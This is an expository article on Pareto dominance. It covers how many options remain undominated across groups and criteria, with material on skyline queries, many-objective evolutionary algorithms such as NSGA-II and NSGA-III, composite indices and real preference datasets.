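Several fields have studied how many options survive, often without using the word "Pareto". Bhattacharjee and colleagues trace the work to a 1966 paper by the statisticians Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and Milton Sobel. Statisticians called the surviving points "admissible". According to Ilienko and Jin, the 1966 paper shows that, with a fixed number of criteria and a long list, about as many options are dominated by exactly one other option as by none. For two people and 100 flats, the expected numbers are 4.2 flats dominated by exactly one other and 5.2 dominated by none.

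Calpine and Golding considered the problem for decisions with several criteria in 1976. In 1978, the year of O'Neill's working paper, Bentley, Kung, Schkolnick and Thompson wrote about the average number of "maxima" in a set of vectors, which helps predict how long some geometric algorithms take. Tiakas, Papadopoulos and Manolopoulos, in *On Estimating the Maximum Domination Value and the Skyline Cardinality*, credit them with an upper bound on this average and credit Buchta, in 1989, with showing that its exact order of growth is (ln m)^(n−1)/(n−1)!. O'Neill's paper appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research* in 1981, as a result about bargaining.

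Database researchers studied the question in the 2000s under the name "skyline queries". A skyline query returns the undominated records, for instance from a list of used cars compared on price, age and mileage. To run a query efficiently, database software needs to estimate how many records the query will return. In *Skyline Cardinality for Relational Processing*, Godfrey (2004) did this for skyline queries using generalized harmonic numbers, the numbers in the recurrence above. In a later article, Godfrey et al. acknowledged that the database field had "rediscovered" an old problem.

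Database researchers also found that the number of undominated options grows quickly with the number of criteria. Chomicki, Ciaccia and Meneghetti note in *Skyline Queries, Front and Back* that the skyline, as this set of options is called, can become too large to be useful. They also prove that an option is in the skyline exactly when it is the sole winner under some scoring rule that never penalizes an improvement on any criterion. Flat C, for example, wins under a rule that uses only Ben's ranking. When eight people judge a thousand options, about 537 remain undominated, and each of them would win under some such rule.

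Their introductory example is an invented student who compares 14 universities by academic rank and financial support. Seven are undominated, whereas two independent criteria would leave only about 3.3 on average. The criteria conflict because higher-ranked universities tend to offer less money. O'Neill's formula gives only an average, and dominance can leave anywhere from one option to all of them, whatever the size of the group.

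### When answers are coarse

O'Neill assumed that people never regard two options as equal. But as Chomicki and colleagues note, hotel and film ratings often use a scale from one to five, and many product features are either present or absent. Suppose each person either approves or disapproves of each option, with equal probability. One option dominates another if everyone who approves of the second also approves of the first, and at least one other person approves of only the first.

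With eight people and a thousand options, between four and five options survive on average, compared with 537 under full rankings. Each option has a 1 in 256 chance that all eight people approve of it, so the list contains about four such options, and these eliminate nearly everything else. Jacobovic and Zuk show that, as the list grows and the number of people stays fixed, the share of options that survive approaches the probability that everybody approves of a given option. For three people that probability is one in eight, so 125,000 of a million options would survive, compared with 104 under full rankings. But everybody approves of all 125,000, so on this scale nobody prefers one to another.

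Coarse answers also raise the number of people needed before most options survive. With n people, a typical option has n/2 approvals, and a given rival has all of them with probability 2^(−n/2). Among m options, there is about one such rival when n is 2 log₂ m, or 20 people for a thousand options, compared with about 7 or 8 under full rankings. Jacobovic and Zuk prove a general version, in which ties of any kind move the threshold from ln m to a fixed multiple of ln m. They also treat options with exactly the same approvals as another option as eliminated, but their calculations suggest the threshold is the same if such options survive. With a million people, few options on any realistic list are dominated under either threshold, as long as approvals are independent and evenly split.

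Coarse answers shorten the list of undominated options by hiding disagreement. If Ana gives flats A and D the same approval because the form has only two boxes, she counts as having no objection to replacing either with the other, although she might have objected if she could have ranked them. The shorter list is reliable only if people don't mind about the differences they could not express.

### Adding people can only keep options in

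Under O'Neill's assumptions, the expected number of undominated options rises with every added person. Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2019), in *Bottom-up approaches to achieve Pareto optimal agreements in group decision making*, return to their theorem that an undominated option stays undominated when more people join the group. This result is stronger because it holds for any set of rankings, however unlikely, as long as nobody is indifferent between options.

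The theorem can fail when people are indifferent. Suppose Dan thinks flats A and D are equally good and better than all the others. For Dan alone, both are undominated. If Ben, who prefers A to D, joins him, A dominates D, and D drops out of the Pareto set. This can happen only if everybody in the smaller group is indifferent between the option that drops out and some rival. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues expect this to become less likely as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody with a preference.

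They propose using the theorem to shorten negotiations. People who trust each other could share their preferences in a small group, find the options that are undominated for them, and bring those options to the full group, where they would still be undominated. Under independent random preferences, four of five people would find 6.86 of the 8.13 undominated options on a list of ten, or about 84 per cent. Small groups find a much smaller share on longer lists. Four of eight people would find only 76 of the 537 undominated options on a list of a thousand, or 14 per cent. Although undominated, the options found this way may be poor for everyone else, because the small group chose them by its own preferences.

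The theorem also means that if two members of a group rank the options in exactly opposite orders, dominance eliminates nothing, however large the group. The two disagree about every pair of options, so neither option in a pair can dominate the other, even if other members are indifferent.

If people's preferences are random and independent, pairs with exactly opposite rankings are common when the list of options is short. Two people rank m options in exactly opposite orders with probability 1/m!, which is 1 in 120 for five flats. Thirty flatmates form 435 pairs, so on average about 3.6 pairs would be exactly opposed. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, of which about 138,000 would be exactly opposed on a list of ten options. With 14 options there would be about six such pairs, and with 15 there would probably be none.

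Every option remains undominated if there is some disagreement about each pair of options, even if different people disagree about different pairs. The three language models in the majority cycle, for example, were all undominated, although no two metrics ranked them in opposite orders. A large group can therefore leave every option on a list of thousands undominated even though no two of its members disagree about every pair.

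## What many-objective optimization found

So far, somebody has always listed the options beforehand. Engineers often have no such list, because a bridge or an engine has more possible designs than anyone could compare. Instead, a computer generates some designs, discards the worse ones, varies the rest and repeats this many times, often using dominance to decide which are worse. Researchers call this many-objective optimization when there are four or more criteria. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a groundwater monitoring problem with six criteria and an aircraft engine controller with eight. Dominance ranks few pairs of designs with that many criteria, and since the early 2000s researchers have been measuring how much this harms the search.

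### How dominance steers the search

The most widely used algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It keeps a fixed number of candidate designs, called the population. Zheng and Doerr (2022), in *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II*, set out what it does in each round, or generation. With a population of 100, the steps are:

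1. The algorithm makes 100 new candidates by combining pairs of old ones and making small random changes. It then pools all 200.
2. It sorts the pool into layers. The first layer contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates. The second contains those that are undominated once the first layer is set aside, and so on.
3. It fills the next population layer by layer, until it reaches a layer that doesn't fit.
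4. From that layer, it takes the candidates with the largest "crowding distance", a measure of how far a candidate is from its neighbours.

In the flats example, A, B and C form the first layer, D the second and E the third. An algorithm with room for four flats would keep A, B, C and D. With room for only two, it would use crowding distance to choose among A, B and C, because none of them dominates another.

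In NSGA-II, the push towards better designs, which researchers call "selection pressure", comes from the layers. If the first layer contains more than 100 of the 200 candidates, all the survivors come from it, and dominance has no influence on which ones they are. The algorithm chooses among them by crowding distance, which favours candidates that differ from the others, whether or not they are any good, so selection is nearly random with respect to quality. The candidates with the highest and lowest values on any criterion get an infinite crowding distance, so one that is excellent on one criterion and terrible on the rest is almost certain to survive.

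O'Neill's formula shows how soon this happens in a pool of 200 random candidates if the criteria are independent.

| Criteria | Expected size of the first layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 39 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 6 | 97 |
| 7 | 126 |
| 8 | 150 |
| 10 | 180 |

Ishibuchi, Tsukamoto and Nojima (2008), in *Evolutionary many-objective optimization*, generated such pools and also found about 20 per cent of the candidates undominated with four criteria and almost all with more than ten. On these figures, the first layer would be too large for the next population with seven or more criteria. But the figures apply only to the start of a search. The algorithm keeps undominated candidates and discards dominated ones, so the first layer soon grows far beyond its size in a random pool.

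### Allmendinger's measurements

The random problems mentioned earlier, in which ten yes-or-no choices give 1,024 solutions, come from a larger experiment in which Allmendinger and colleagues generated 30 such problems and varied the number of criteria from 2 to 20. On each criterion, each possible answer to a choice has a random score between 0 and 1, and a solution's value is the average of its ten scores.

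With two criteria, less than 5 per cent of the solutions were undominated. The share was about 50 per cent with seven criteria and over 99 per cent in every problem with 20. O'Neill's formula gives 0.7, 40 and 99.9 per cent for a list of this length. With few criteria, the test problems had more undominated solutions than independent rankings would produce. Chance correlation between criteria is probably part of the reason, since it can be large when only ten choices determine every value. A chance conflict between two criteria tends to add more undominated solutions than an equal amount of agreement removes.

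The researchers also drew random populations of ten solutions from these problems. The table's second column shows their results, and the third repeats the earlier table's values for ten options, with six criteria added.

| Criteria | Measured share undominated | Share from O'Neill's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30% | 29% |
| 3 | about 50% | 51% |
| 4 | more than 70% | 69% |
| 6 | more than 90% | 89% |

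The agreement is close. Allmendinger and colleagues thought that dependencies between the solutions might make this share difficult to derive theoretically, but as with ranked pairs, such dependencies don't affect the expected number. The undominated share was smaller in larger populations, but with at least 12 criteria it was above 90 per cent for every population size. The formula also gives 90 per cent for a thousand options and 12 criteria.

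With many criteria, the undominated solutions are also spread more widely. With few criteria, two undominated solutions tend to share many of their ten choices, so combining them can produce another good one. With more than 13 criteria, they differed in as many choices as two random solutions. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that blindly combining solutions then passes on few good parts, if any.

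Computing time increases too. Many algorithms keep an archive of every undominated solution found so far and check each new solution against it. With few criteria, clever storage methods avoid most comparisons. In a larger test with 65,536 solutions and 20 criteria, the time per check grew in proportion to the size of the archive for all four storage methods. This proportional growth began somewhere between four and eight criteria, depending on the method.

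### Searching with four or more criteria

These figures describe which solutions exist, but a search could still do well if it needed dominance to settle only a few comparisons. Ishibuchi and colleagues tested this on the problem of choosing which of 500 items to pack within fixed weight limits, where each item has a separate value for each criterion. They ran the NSGA-II algorithm ten times on versions with two, four, six and eight criteria, using a population of 100 for 100,000 generations.

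With four criteria, far more than half of the pooled candidates were undominated after about the first 50 generations. The researchers measured progress by adding up each candidate's values on all the criteria and tracking the highest total in the population. Progress slowed as they added criteria and was very slow with eight. With four and six criteria, the highest total rose and later fell, which it never did with two. The algorithm had found good all-round candidates and then discarded them. It progressed quickly towards such candidates only while fewer than half of the pool was undominated.

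The total is only one measure of quality, and it gives every criterion the same weight. By another measure, the range of values the candidates covered, the population was improving after the first layer outgrew the available places. Selection by crowding distance would be expected to widen that range. Ishibuchi and colleagues use two undominated candidates judged on five criteria to illustrate the problem. One is good on all five, while the other is much worse on four and better only on the fifth. NSGA-II ranks the second one higher because its lead on the fifth criterion gives it an infinite crowding distance.

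If selection is nearly random, a search that doesn't select at all should do about as well. Knowles and Corne (2007), in *Quantifying the effects of objective space dimension in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, compared a well-known evolutionary algorithm with random sampling by how much of the true Pareto set each found. With ten criteria, random sampling compared favourably with the algorithm over a range of correlations between the criteria, even though each criterion was fairly easy to optimize on its own. This is partly due to their measure, since a random draw will often find an undominated solution when a large share of all solutions is undominated.

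Corne and Knowles measured the contribution of dominance more directly in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009, first presented in 2007). They compared seven ways of choosing which candidates to vary. One method chose at random from the undominated candidates and another chose at random from the whole population, so comparing the two shows the gain from leaving out dominated candidates. Corne and Knowles tested the methods on a travelling-salesperson problem with 30 cities, in which each criterion has its own table of distances. They varied how strongly the criteria agreed or conflicted, over five levels, and ran each combination 20 times.

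With five criteria, choosing among the undominated candidates was significantly better at all five levels. With ten, it was better only at the level where the criteria agreed most. With 15 and 20, the experiment found no significant difference at any level. (Dominance still determined which solutions went into the archive, so the comparison covers only the choice of candidates to vary.)

Most of the seven methods used some other way of ranking undominated candidates. Average ranking, which ranks the undominated candidates on each criterion separately and adds up the ranks, did best in most settings. But no method beat random search when many criteria conflicted strongly, such as with 20 criteria at the most conflicting level. Corne and Knowles connect this to Olivier Teytaud's proof that, with many conflicting criteria, a search cannot be much faster than random search. This limit isn't specific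 to NSGA-II's design.

### When the criteria largely agree

In three of the experiments above, the criteria were independent or only moderately related. In *Behavior of EMO Algorithms on Many-Objective Optimization Problems with Correlated Objectives*, Ishibuchi, Akedo and colleagues (2011) returned to the packing problem to see what happens when the criteria are nearly the same. They took the version with two criteria and added up to eight more, each a mixture of 90 per cent of one original criterion and 10 per cent of a new random one. If the original and the random criterion are independent, the mixture has a correlation of about 0.99 with the original.

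With four or more independent criteria, nearly all of NSGA-II's population was undominated within 100 generations. With the near-copies, the undominated share was almost the same for ten criteria as for two, and progress towards good all-round solutions did not slow down. Results were similar for SPEA2, another algorithm that relies on dominance. Adding criteria that were exact combinations of the original two, such as the first plus a tenth of the second, also did no harm. That particular combination can never fall when both originals rise, so it is redundant in the sense described earlier.

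In one case, extra criteria improved NSGA-II's solutions as judged on the original two criteria alone. The solutions were about 2 per cent better, by a standard measure, when it searched with ten combined criteria than with the original two, because its candidates spread out more. When it searched with ten independent criteria, they were about 6 per cent worse.

Dominance can also work when there are many criteria but few ways for the candidates to differ. In one test, each candidate is a point on a map, and each criterion is the distance to one of the eight corners of an octagon. Every point inside the octagon is undominated. NSGA-II covered the octagon well, and did equally well with four fixed points. Ishibuchi and colleagues cite work by Oliver Schütze and others suggesting that additional criteria need not make a problem harder if they don't add dimensions to the set of best trade-offs.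 On a map, that set can have at most two dimensions, regardless of the number of criteria.

Dominance-based search therefore still works with eight or ten criteria if the criteria are close copies of a few underlying ones, or if the candidates can vary in only a few ways. Moderate agreement between criteria helps much less. At the highest level of agreement in the travelling-salesperson experiment, each new criterion was a weighted mix of 40 per cent the previous criterion and 60 per cent new random numbers. Dominance then helped with ten criteria, but not with 15.

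### Replacing dominance with other judgements

When dominance gives too little guidance, algorithm designers add another way of comparing candidates. The survey *Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2015) sorts the remedies into seven classes, including looser versions of the dominance test and methods that reduce the number of criteria. Three other approaches are especially common, and each requires information that the Pareto test does not.

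The oldest method is to combine the criteria into one score, usually a weighted sum. The weights set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another, which the Pareto test doesn't require. A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose three designs score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two criteria. None dominates another, but (4, 4) never wins. If the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4, while one of the others scores at least 5. Some methods therefore choose the design whose largest weighted shortfall from the best value on any criterion is smallest. With equal weights, (4, 4) then wins, because its largest shortfall before weighting is 6, compared with 10 for the other two.

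Allmendinger and colleagues describe "decomposition" methods, which use many sets of weights instead of committing to one. The best known is MOEA/D, which gives each member of the population its own weights. In the 2011 packing experiments by Ishibuchi and colleagues, MOEA/D led NSGA-II in hypervolume by about 5 per cent with two independent criteria, 17 per cent with four and 21 per cent with six. With the near-copies, its lead was only about 7 per cent with four or six criteria, and its progress towards all-round solutions slowed as criteria were added.

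It is hard to cover all the possible weights when there are many criteria. For ten criteria, Ishibuchi and colleagues used the 220 sets of weights in which every weight is a multiple of one third. The weights in each set add up to one, so each score used at most three of the ten criteria. Including all ten in even one set would require steps of one tenth or smaller. Steps of one tenth give 92,378 sets, and only one of them, with equal weights, includes every criterion.

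Hypervolume can also guide the search, as in the algorithm SMS-EMOA, which keeps the candidates that contribute most to it. With two criteria, the hypervolume of a set of designs is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to each design. Dominated designs add nothing to this area, so hypervolume never conflicts with dominance. But it requires numerical values on every criterion, and its ranking of undominated designs depends on the reference point. Suppose one design scores (0.9, 0.2) and another (0.5, 0.5). The balanced design has the larger area when measured from (0, 0), at 0.25 against 0.18, but the lopsided design has the larger area when measured from (−1, −1), at 2.28 against 2.25. Computing the hypervolume also becomes slow with many criteria, and Ishibuchi and colleagues used it only up to six.

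NSGA-III, which Deb and Himanshu Jain published in 2014, keeps the layers of NSGA-II and replaces only the crowding distance. According to *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* (Opris, Dang and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm first rescales every criterion to a common range. It then sets up reference points representing evenly spaced mixtures of the criteria and assigns each candidate to the nearest one. When only part of a layer fits, it repeatedly picks a candidate assigned to the reference point with the fewest survivors. This assumes that the rescaled criteria are comparable and that every mixture deserves equal representation. A user who disagrees can choose different reference points.

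Average ranking needs less information, since it uses only the order of the candidates on each criterion. Voting theorists know a version of it as the Borda count. It still treats the criteria as equally important, and the order of two candidates can change when a third joins or leaves the list. Arrow's theorem implies that any complete ranking based on orders alone must have this flaw or another.

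A plausible judgement can also make a search worse. Corne and Knowles found that choosing candidates by the sum of their rescaled criteria did significantly worse than choosing them at random in every travelling-salesperson test with five or ten criteria. They think it concentrated the search on balanced compromises, which make up a shrinking share of the undominated solutions as criteria multiply. In 2008, Ishibuchi and colleagues found that adding the total of all the criteria to each one made NSGA-II move faster towards good all-round solutions but cover a narrower range. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wants.

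### How much of the failure is due to dominance

Early experiments suggested that NSGA-II fails with many criteria because dominance no longer distinguishes between candidates. Since 2022, mathematical work has attributed part of the failure to the crowding distance. Zheng and Doerr studied a deliberately simple problem called OneMinMax. A solution is a string of zeros and ones divided into blocks, and each block supplies two criteria, the number of zeros and the number of ones. Every solution is undominated, because adding a one to a block removes a zero. The algorithm must find every possible combination of criterion values.

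With two criteria, NSGA-II finds all the combinations quickly. Zheng and Doerr prove that with three or more, the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if its population is several times larger than the number of combinations. Until that much time has passed, it keeps missing a fixed share of them.

They give an example with four criteria and five candidates. One candidate is balanced and scores 100 on every criterion. Two others score 0 on the third criterion and 200 on the fourth. On the first two criteria, one of this pair scores 99 and then 101, and the other the reverse. The last two candidates follow the same pattern with the two halves swapped, so their 0 and 200 are on the first two criteria. The balanced candidate is far from all the others, since each of them differs from it by 100 on two criteria. But NSGA-II computes crowding distance one criterion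 at a time. On every criterion, the balanced candidate's neighbours score 99 and 101, and the scores span 101 points. Its crowding distance is therefore 4 × 2/101, or about 0.08, the smallest of the five, so NSGA-II would discard it first.

With two criteria this can't happen. If no candidate dominates another, sorting them from best to worst on one criterion sorts them from worst to best on the other, so neighbours on one criterion are neighbours on both.

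Repairing the crowding distance is enough for NSGA-II to solve these test problems. Zheng, Gao and Doerr (2024), in *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II*, measure distances across all the criteria together and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They prove that the repaired version is about as fast as NSGA-III and SMS-EMOA on four standard problems, for any fixed number of criteria. Opris (2025), in *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III*, reports that Doerr and two other colleagues also repaired NSGA-II by adding a simple tie-breaking rule.

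These proofs assume a population at least as large as the largest possible set of solutions that don't dominate each other, so the algorithm never has to discard an undominated solution for lack of space. They therefore don't show that dominance guides a search well when there are many criteria. For OneMinMax with n criteria and strings of L bits, the minimum population is (2L/n + 1)^(n/2) solutions. The table shows this number for strings of 100 bits.

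| Criteria | Population needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 101 |
| 4 | 2,601 |
| 10 | about 4.1 million |
| 20 | about 26 billion |

The guarantee applies to a fixed number of criteria, and the population it requires soon becomes impractically large as that number rises. With a population of 100, as in the 2008 packing experiments, the algorithm must discard most undominated candidates, and dominance provides no basis for choosing which ones. So the recent proofs and the early experiments are compatible. The crowding distance made NSGA-II worse than necessary with three or more criteria, but repairing it doesn't increase the number of pairs that dominance can rank.

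Opris notes that experiments have shown NSGA-III to be efficient with four or more criteria, but that researchers still don't know when and why it performs well. Opris therefore returns to two criteria and proves that even there, for suitable population sizes, NSGA-III is faster than NSGA-II on OneMinMax. *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis of NSGA-III to any number of criteria, on a harder problem in which the search can get stuck at solutions that look best locally. The number of generations in its main bound depends on the ratio of (2L/n + 1)^(n/2) to the population size, and so again on how many undominated solutions the algorithm can keep.

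## How shared preferences change the numbers

Ten criteria did little harm to a search when most of them nearly duplicated two others. People's tastes also overlap, though less neatly. Almost everyone would rather pay less for the same flat, but people disagree about living above a bar. The share of people who prefer x to y, written p as before, therefore varies between pairs of options. This variation raises the share of pairs that dominance ranks, by an amount that depends on the distribution of p.

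### When agreement varies from pair to pair

Suppose a group of n people comes at random from a much larger population, in which a share p prefers x to y and nobody is indifferent. All n agree with probability p^n + (1−p)^n, so the share of pairs that dominance ranks is the average of this quantity over all pairs. The simplest assumption is that every value of p is equally common. The average of p^n is then 1/(n+1), and so is the average of (1−p)^n, which makes the share of ranked pairs

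2/(n+1).

With shared preferences, Pareto dominance settles 18 per cent of choices for ten people, compared with 0.2 per cent under even odds. For a thousand people it settles 0.2 per cent, and for a million, two in a million. The share still falls towards zero, but making the group ten times larger only divides it by about ten, whereas under even odds each extra person halves it.

Gehrlein and Lepelley discuss an election model that leads to the same result. It treats every possible division of the votes as equally likely. With two options, x and y, the number of people who prefer x can be anything from 0 to n. Two of these n + 1 divisions are unanimous, so the probability of unanimity is 2/(n + 1). An urn version of the model gives the same probability. The urn starts with one ball for x and one for y. Each voter draws a ball at random, prefers that option, and puts the ball back with another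 of the same kind. The second voter agrees with the first with probability 2/3, the third agrees with both, if they agree, with probability 3/4, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives 2/(n + 1). If the first 99 voters are unanimous, the hundredth joins them with probability 100/101, because their unanimity is evidence that nearly everybody agrees about this pair.

As n grows, p^n tends to zero unless p is exactly 1, so the share of pairs that dominance ranks approaches the share on which the whole population agrees. If everyone agrees on 10 per cent of pairs and p is uniform over the rest, dominance ranks 10.2 per cent of all pairs for a thousand people, and never less than 10 per cent however large the group. How fast the share approaches this limit depends on how many pairs have very little dissent. A group of n people has a reasonable chance of being unanimous on a pair only if fewer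 than about one in n of the population dissents, and under uniform p about 2 pairs in every n meet that condition.

A group drawn at random from a large population can expect to agree on at least 2^(1−n) of the pairs if nobody is indifferent, because p^n + (1−p)^n is smallest when p = 1/2. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) prove a similar result about majority cycles in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. For three candidates and a very large sample, independent random preferences make cycles more likely than preferences drawn from any other population, unless that population's own majorities already form a cycle. A group can expect to agree on less than 2^(1−n) of the pairs only when its members are not drawn independently from a population, as with the people who divided a sum of money.

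### The same average agreement with different results

*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard measure of how far voters agree. For each pair of candidates, the measure takes the difference between the shares of voters who prefer each candidate, then averages these differences over all pairs. It is 1 if everyone has the same ranking and 0 if every pair splits the voters evenly.

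The share of pairs that dominance ranks in an electorate cannot exceed this index, because each unanimous pair adds a full 1 to the sum. But the index is a poor guide to how far below it the share will fall. Each population in the table has an index of about 0.5, and the entries show the share of pairs that dominance ranks for a random group.

| Population | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
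|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on half of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every value of p is equally common | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three quarters prefer the same option in every pair | 5.6% | 3 in 10 trillion | about 10^−125 |

In one population, everybody might agree that the upper half of a list beats the lower half but order each half at random. In another, half the people might share a single ranking while the other half rank at random. You could not tell these populations apart from their average agreement alone, although their chances of settling a choice by dominance are very different.

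The index is 0 both for a population that holds every possible ranking in equal numbers and for one split into two equal camps with exactly opposite rankings. Faliszewski and colleagues propose further indices to tell them apart. Their polarization index depends on how much better two representative rankings describe the voters than one does. The improvement is large for two camps and much smaller for a fully diverse population.

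Dominance ranks the same average share of pairs, 2^(1−n) for n people, whether preferences are independent and random or split between two equal, opposed camps. But the two cases leave different numbers of options undominated. Suppose three people choose among five flats. If they are drawn at random from two camps that rank the flats in opposite orders, there is a one in four chance that all three are from the same camp, which leaves one flat undominated. Otherwise, all five remain. The average is four, compared with 3.34 under independent random preferences. A polarized population can therefore leave more options undominated, even though no population makes ranked pairs rarer than independent random preferences do.

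### People who weigh the same features differently

p may vary because people care about the same features of the options but weigh them differently. Suppose flats differ in two features, quiet and light, and each person judges a flat by a weighted sum of its scores on the two. We can draw a person's weights as an arrow pointing in the direction of the change they would like most. The move from flat y to flat x also has a direction, and a person prefers x if that direction is less than 90 degrees from their arrow.

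If the population's arrows fan out over an angle A, the two flats are unranked when the line at right angles to the move passes through the fan, because there are then people on both sides of it. As the move turns through half a circle, or π radians, this line sweeps through every direction once, and for a stretch of length A it lies inside the fan. If moves in every direction are equally likely, dominance therefore ranks a share of

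1 − A/π

of the pairs, as long as A is less than π. A fan of 60 degrees gives 67 per cent.

The number of people doesn't appear in this formula because only the two outermost people matter. A small random group usually leaves out the population's two outermost people, so it agrees on slightly more pairs. If people are spread evenly across the 60-degree fan, ten of them agree on 73 per cent of pairs on average and a hundred agree on 67.3 per cent. This matches the earlier result, in which the whole population agrees on two thirds of the pairs and p is uniform over the other third.

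With more than two features, a natural counterpart of the fan is a round cone with half-angle θ, the angle between its central axis and its edge. Everyone agrees on a pair if the move is within 90° − θ of the axis or of the opposite direction. With three features, this happens for a share 1 − sin θ of all moves. The table gives the share for a half-angle of 30°.

| Features | Share of pairs that everyone ranks the same way |
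|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 2% |

The people in the cone differ from each other no more in the last row than in the first. The two who differ most have arrows 60 degrees apart, so they agree on two thirds of the pairs however many features there are. But when options can vary in many ways, nearly every move is almost at right angles to the axis, so the average person barely gains or loses from it. Small differences in weights are then enough to make people disagree about it. For everybody to agree on half of the pairs with ten features, the cone's half-angle would have to shrink to about 13 degrees.

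There are also many more people who can block a pair. In two dimensions, any pair that somebody blocks is blocked by at least one of the two outermost people. A cone in three or more dimensions has a whole rim of outermost people, each of whom blocks some pairs that nobody else does. People inside the cone never add a conflict, because their weights are mixtures of the weights on the rim, so any move that is good for everyone on the rim is also good for them.

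In this model, the number of features matters in the way the number of people did before. In the extreme case, people agree only that more of every feature is better, and every possible set of positive weights is held by someone. Dominance then ranks a pair only if one option is at least as good on every feature, which has probability 2^(1−d) for d independent features. With three features, a million people who weigh them differently would agree on at least a quarter of the pairs.

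Both figures assume that moves in every direction are equally likely. Landlords charge more for better flats, so once rent counts as a feature, most real choices between flats involve giving up one thing for another, and people disagree about those choices. When features rise and fall together instead, dominance settles more choices than the formula predicts.

### Countries under any set of weights

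The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index scores countries on health, education and income, which tend to rise and fall together, and averages the three scores with equal weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) prove in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that the order of two countries holds under every choice of weights only if the higher-ranked country is at least as good on all three scores. If it is worse on one, putting nearly all the weight on that score reverses the order.

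In the index for 2004, Australia led Sweden by about 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia's lead held under any weights because it scored higher on every component. Ireland's lead disappeared if the weight on health rose by ten percentage points, with half taken from education and half from income.

Of the 15,576 possible pairs of 177 countries, 10,875 (69.8 per cent) kept the same order whatever the weights. If the three scores were independent, the figure would be 25 per cent. When all three scores put two countries in the same order, all three pairs of scores agree. Otherwise, ignoring ties, exactly one pair of scores agrees. Two scores therefore agree on about 80 per cent of country pairs on average, since 0.698 + 0.302/3 is about 0.80. Kendall's τ, the usual measure of such agreement, is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they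 disagree, and here it averages about 0.6. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, show that the link between robust comparisons and Kendall's τ is general, and also examine indices of economic freedom and environmental performance.

Among the top ten countries, only 4 of the 45 comparisons (9 per cent) were fully robust, fewer than independent scores would produce. Dominance easily separates rich countries from poor ones, but the top countries are close together and each leads on something different. The same is likely when people choose among flats or policies. Shared preferences make it easier to use dominance to reject options that were never serious contenders, but they help much less in choosing among the rest.

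The 69.8 per cent also applies only to comparisons between countries in one year. Seth and McGillivray (2016), in *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, looked at countries' improvements on the same index between 1980 and 2013 and found that more than two thirds were not robust to their chosen set of alternative weights.

### Films, sushi and parties

The experiments by Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues mentioned earlier are a direct test of how far real preferences depart from O'Neill's formula. In 2016 they used seven collections of preferences:

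| Choice | Options | People |
|---|---|---|
| University courses | 6 | 153 |
| Sushi | 10 | 5,000 |
| Books | 23 | 7 |
| Films | 298 | 10 |
| Holidays | 1,024 | 9 |
| Symposium plans | 2,305 | 9 |
| Party plans | 3,072 | 24 |

The researchers formed up to a thousand random groups of each size, concentrating on groups of five, seven and nine, and counted the undominated options. In six of the seven collections, the share of options in the Pareto set grew more slowly with group size than the formula predicts. The gap was especially wide for courses, sushi, books and films. Some of these options are popular with almost everybody, and tastes also fall into clusters, such as readers who like fantasy novels. For sushi, the researchers added up points from each person's ranking of ten kinds, and the totals imply that people placed fatty tuna almost five places higher on average than cucumber rolls.

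Only the symposium plans matched the formula. The computer scientists who supplied those preferences had no particular conference in mind, and the speakers were invented, so there were no shared favourites.

In 2019 Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues extended the experiment to 21 real collections, adding elections in Glasgow and Minneapolis, the judging of a skating championship and ratings of jokes, among others. They sorted the collections into three levels of conflict according to how closely people's rankings matched, and tested groups of three to nine. The second column of the table shows how far the share of undominated options was below O'Neill's prediction. For groups of nine, the other two columns show how much of the group's Pareto set two or eight members would find on their own.

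| Conflict | Gap below O'Neill's formula | Found by two of the nine | Found by eight of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 percentage points | 35% | 92% |
| Mild | 17 percentage points | 22% | 91% |
| High | 7 percentage points | 6% | 85% |

Only the symposium plans and a collection about a tram line, both with high conflict, had undominated sets that grew at least as fast as the formula predicts. Where conflict was low, a third of the options left undominated with all nine people were already undominated with two, but the ninth person still added about 8 per cent of the final set.

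The researchers also generated artificial populations with 1 to 20 clusters of taste, and had groups of seven choose from a thousand options. The share of undominated options rose faster and faster as conflict increased, but stayed below half. O'Neill's formula gives 40 per cent for groups and lists of this size. The formula should be nearly right with 20 clusters, because seven people then come from about six clusters and their preferences are nearly independent.

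Shared taste is probably not the only reason for the gaps. Many of the real collections contain ties, which can also shorten the list of undominated options, as coarse answers do. Ties can't explain everything, because the sushi data consist of rankings and still fell short of the formula, but they may have contributed a good deal for books and films. Ties also allow an option to drop out of the Pareto set as a group grows, but this happened rarely. In the 2016 experiment, at most about 5 per cent of the options that a smaller group left undominated became dominated in the full group, and in 2019 the highest average was 1.15 per cent.

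Some of the collections are very small. Nine people can form only one group of nine, and the seven readers can't form any. In 2019 the researchers found that dominance always eliminated something, even for the largest groups and the shortest lists. But nine people are too few to show what happens in large groups. With nine people and 3,072 options, even O'Neill's formula predicts that about half the options are dominated. The researchers recommend their method of working through subgroups only for small and medium-sized groups, unless conflict is low.

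### Larger collections of real rankings

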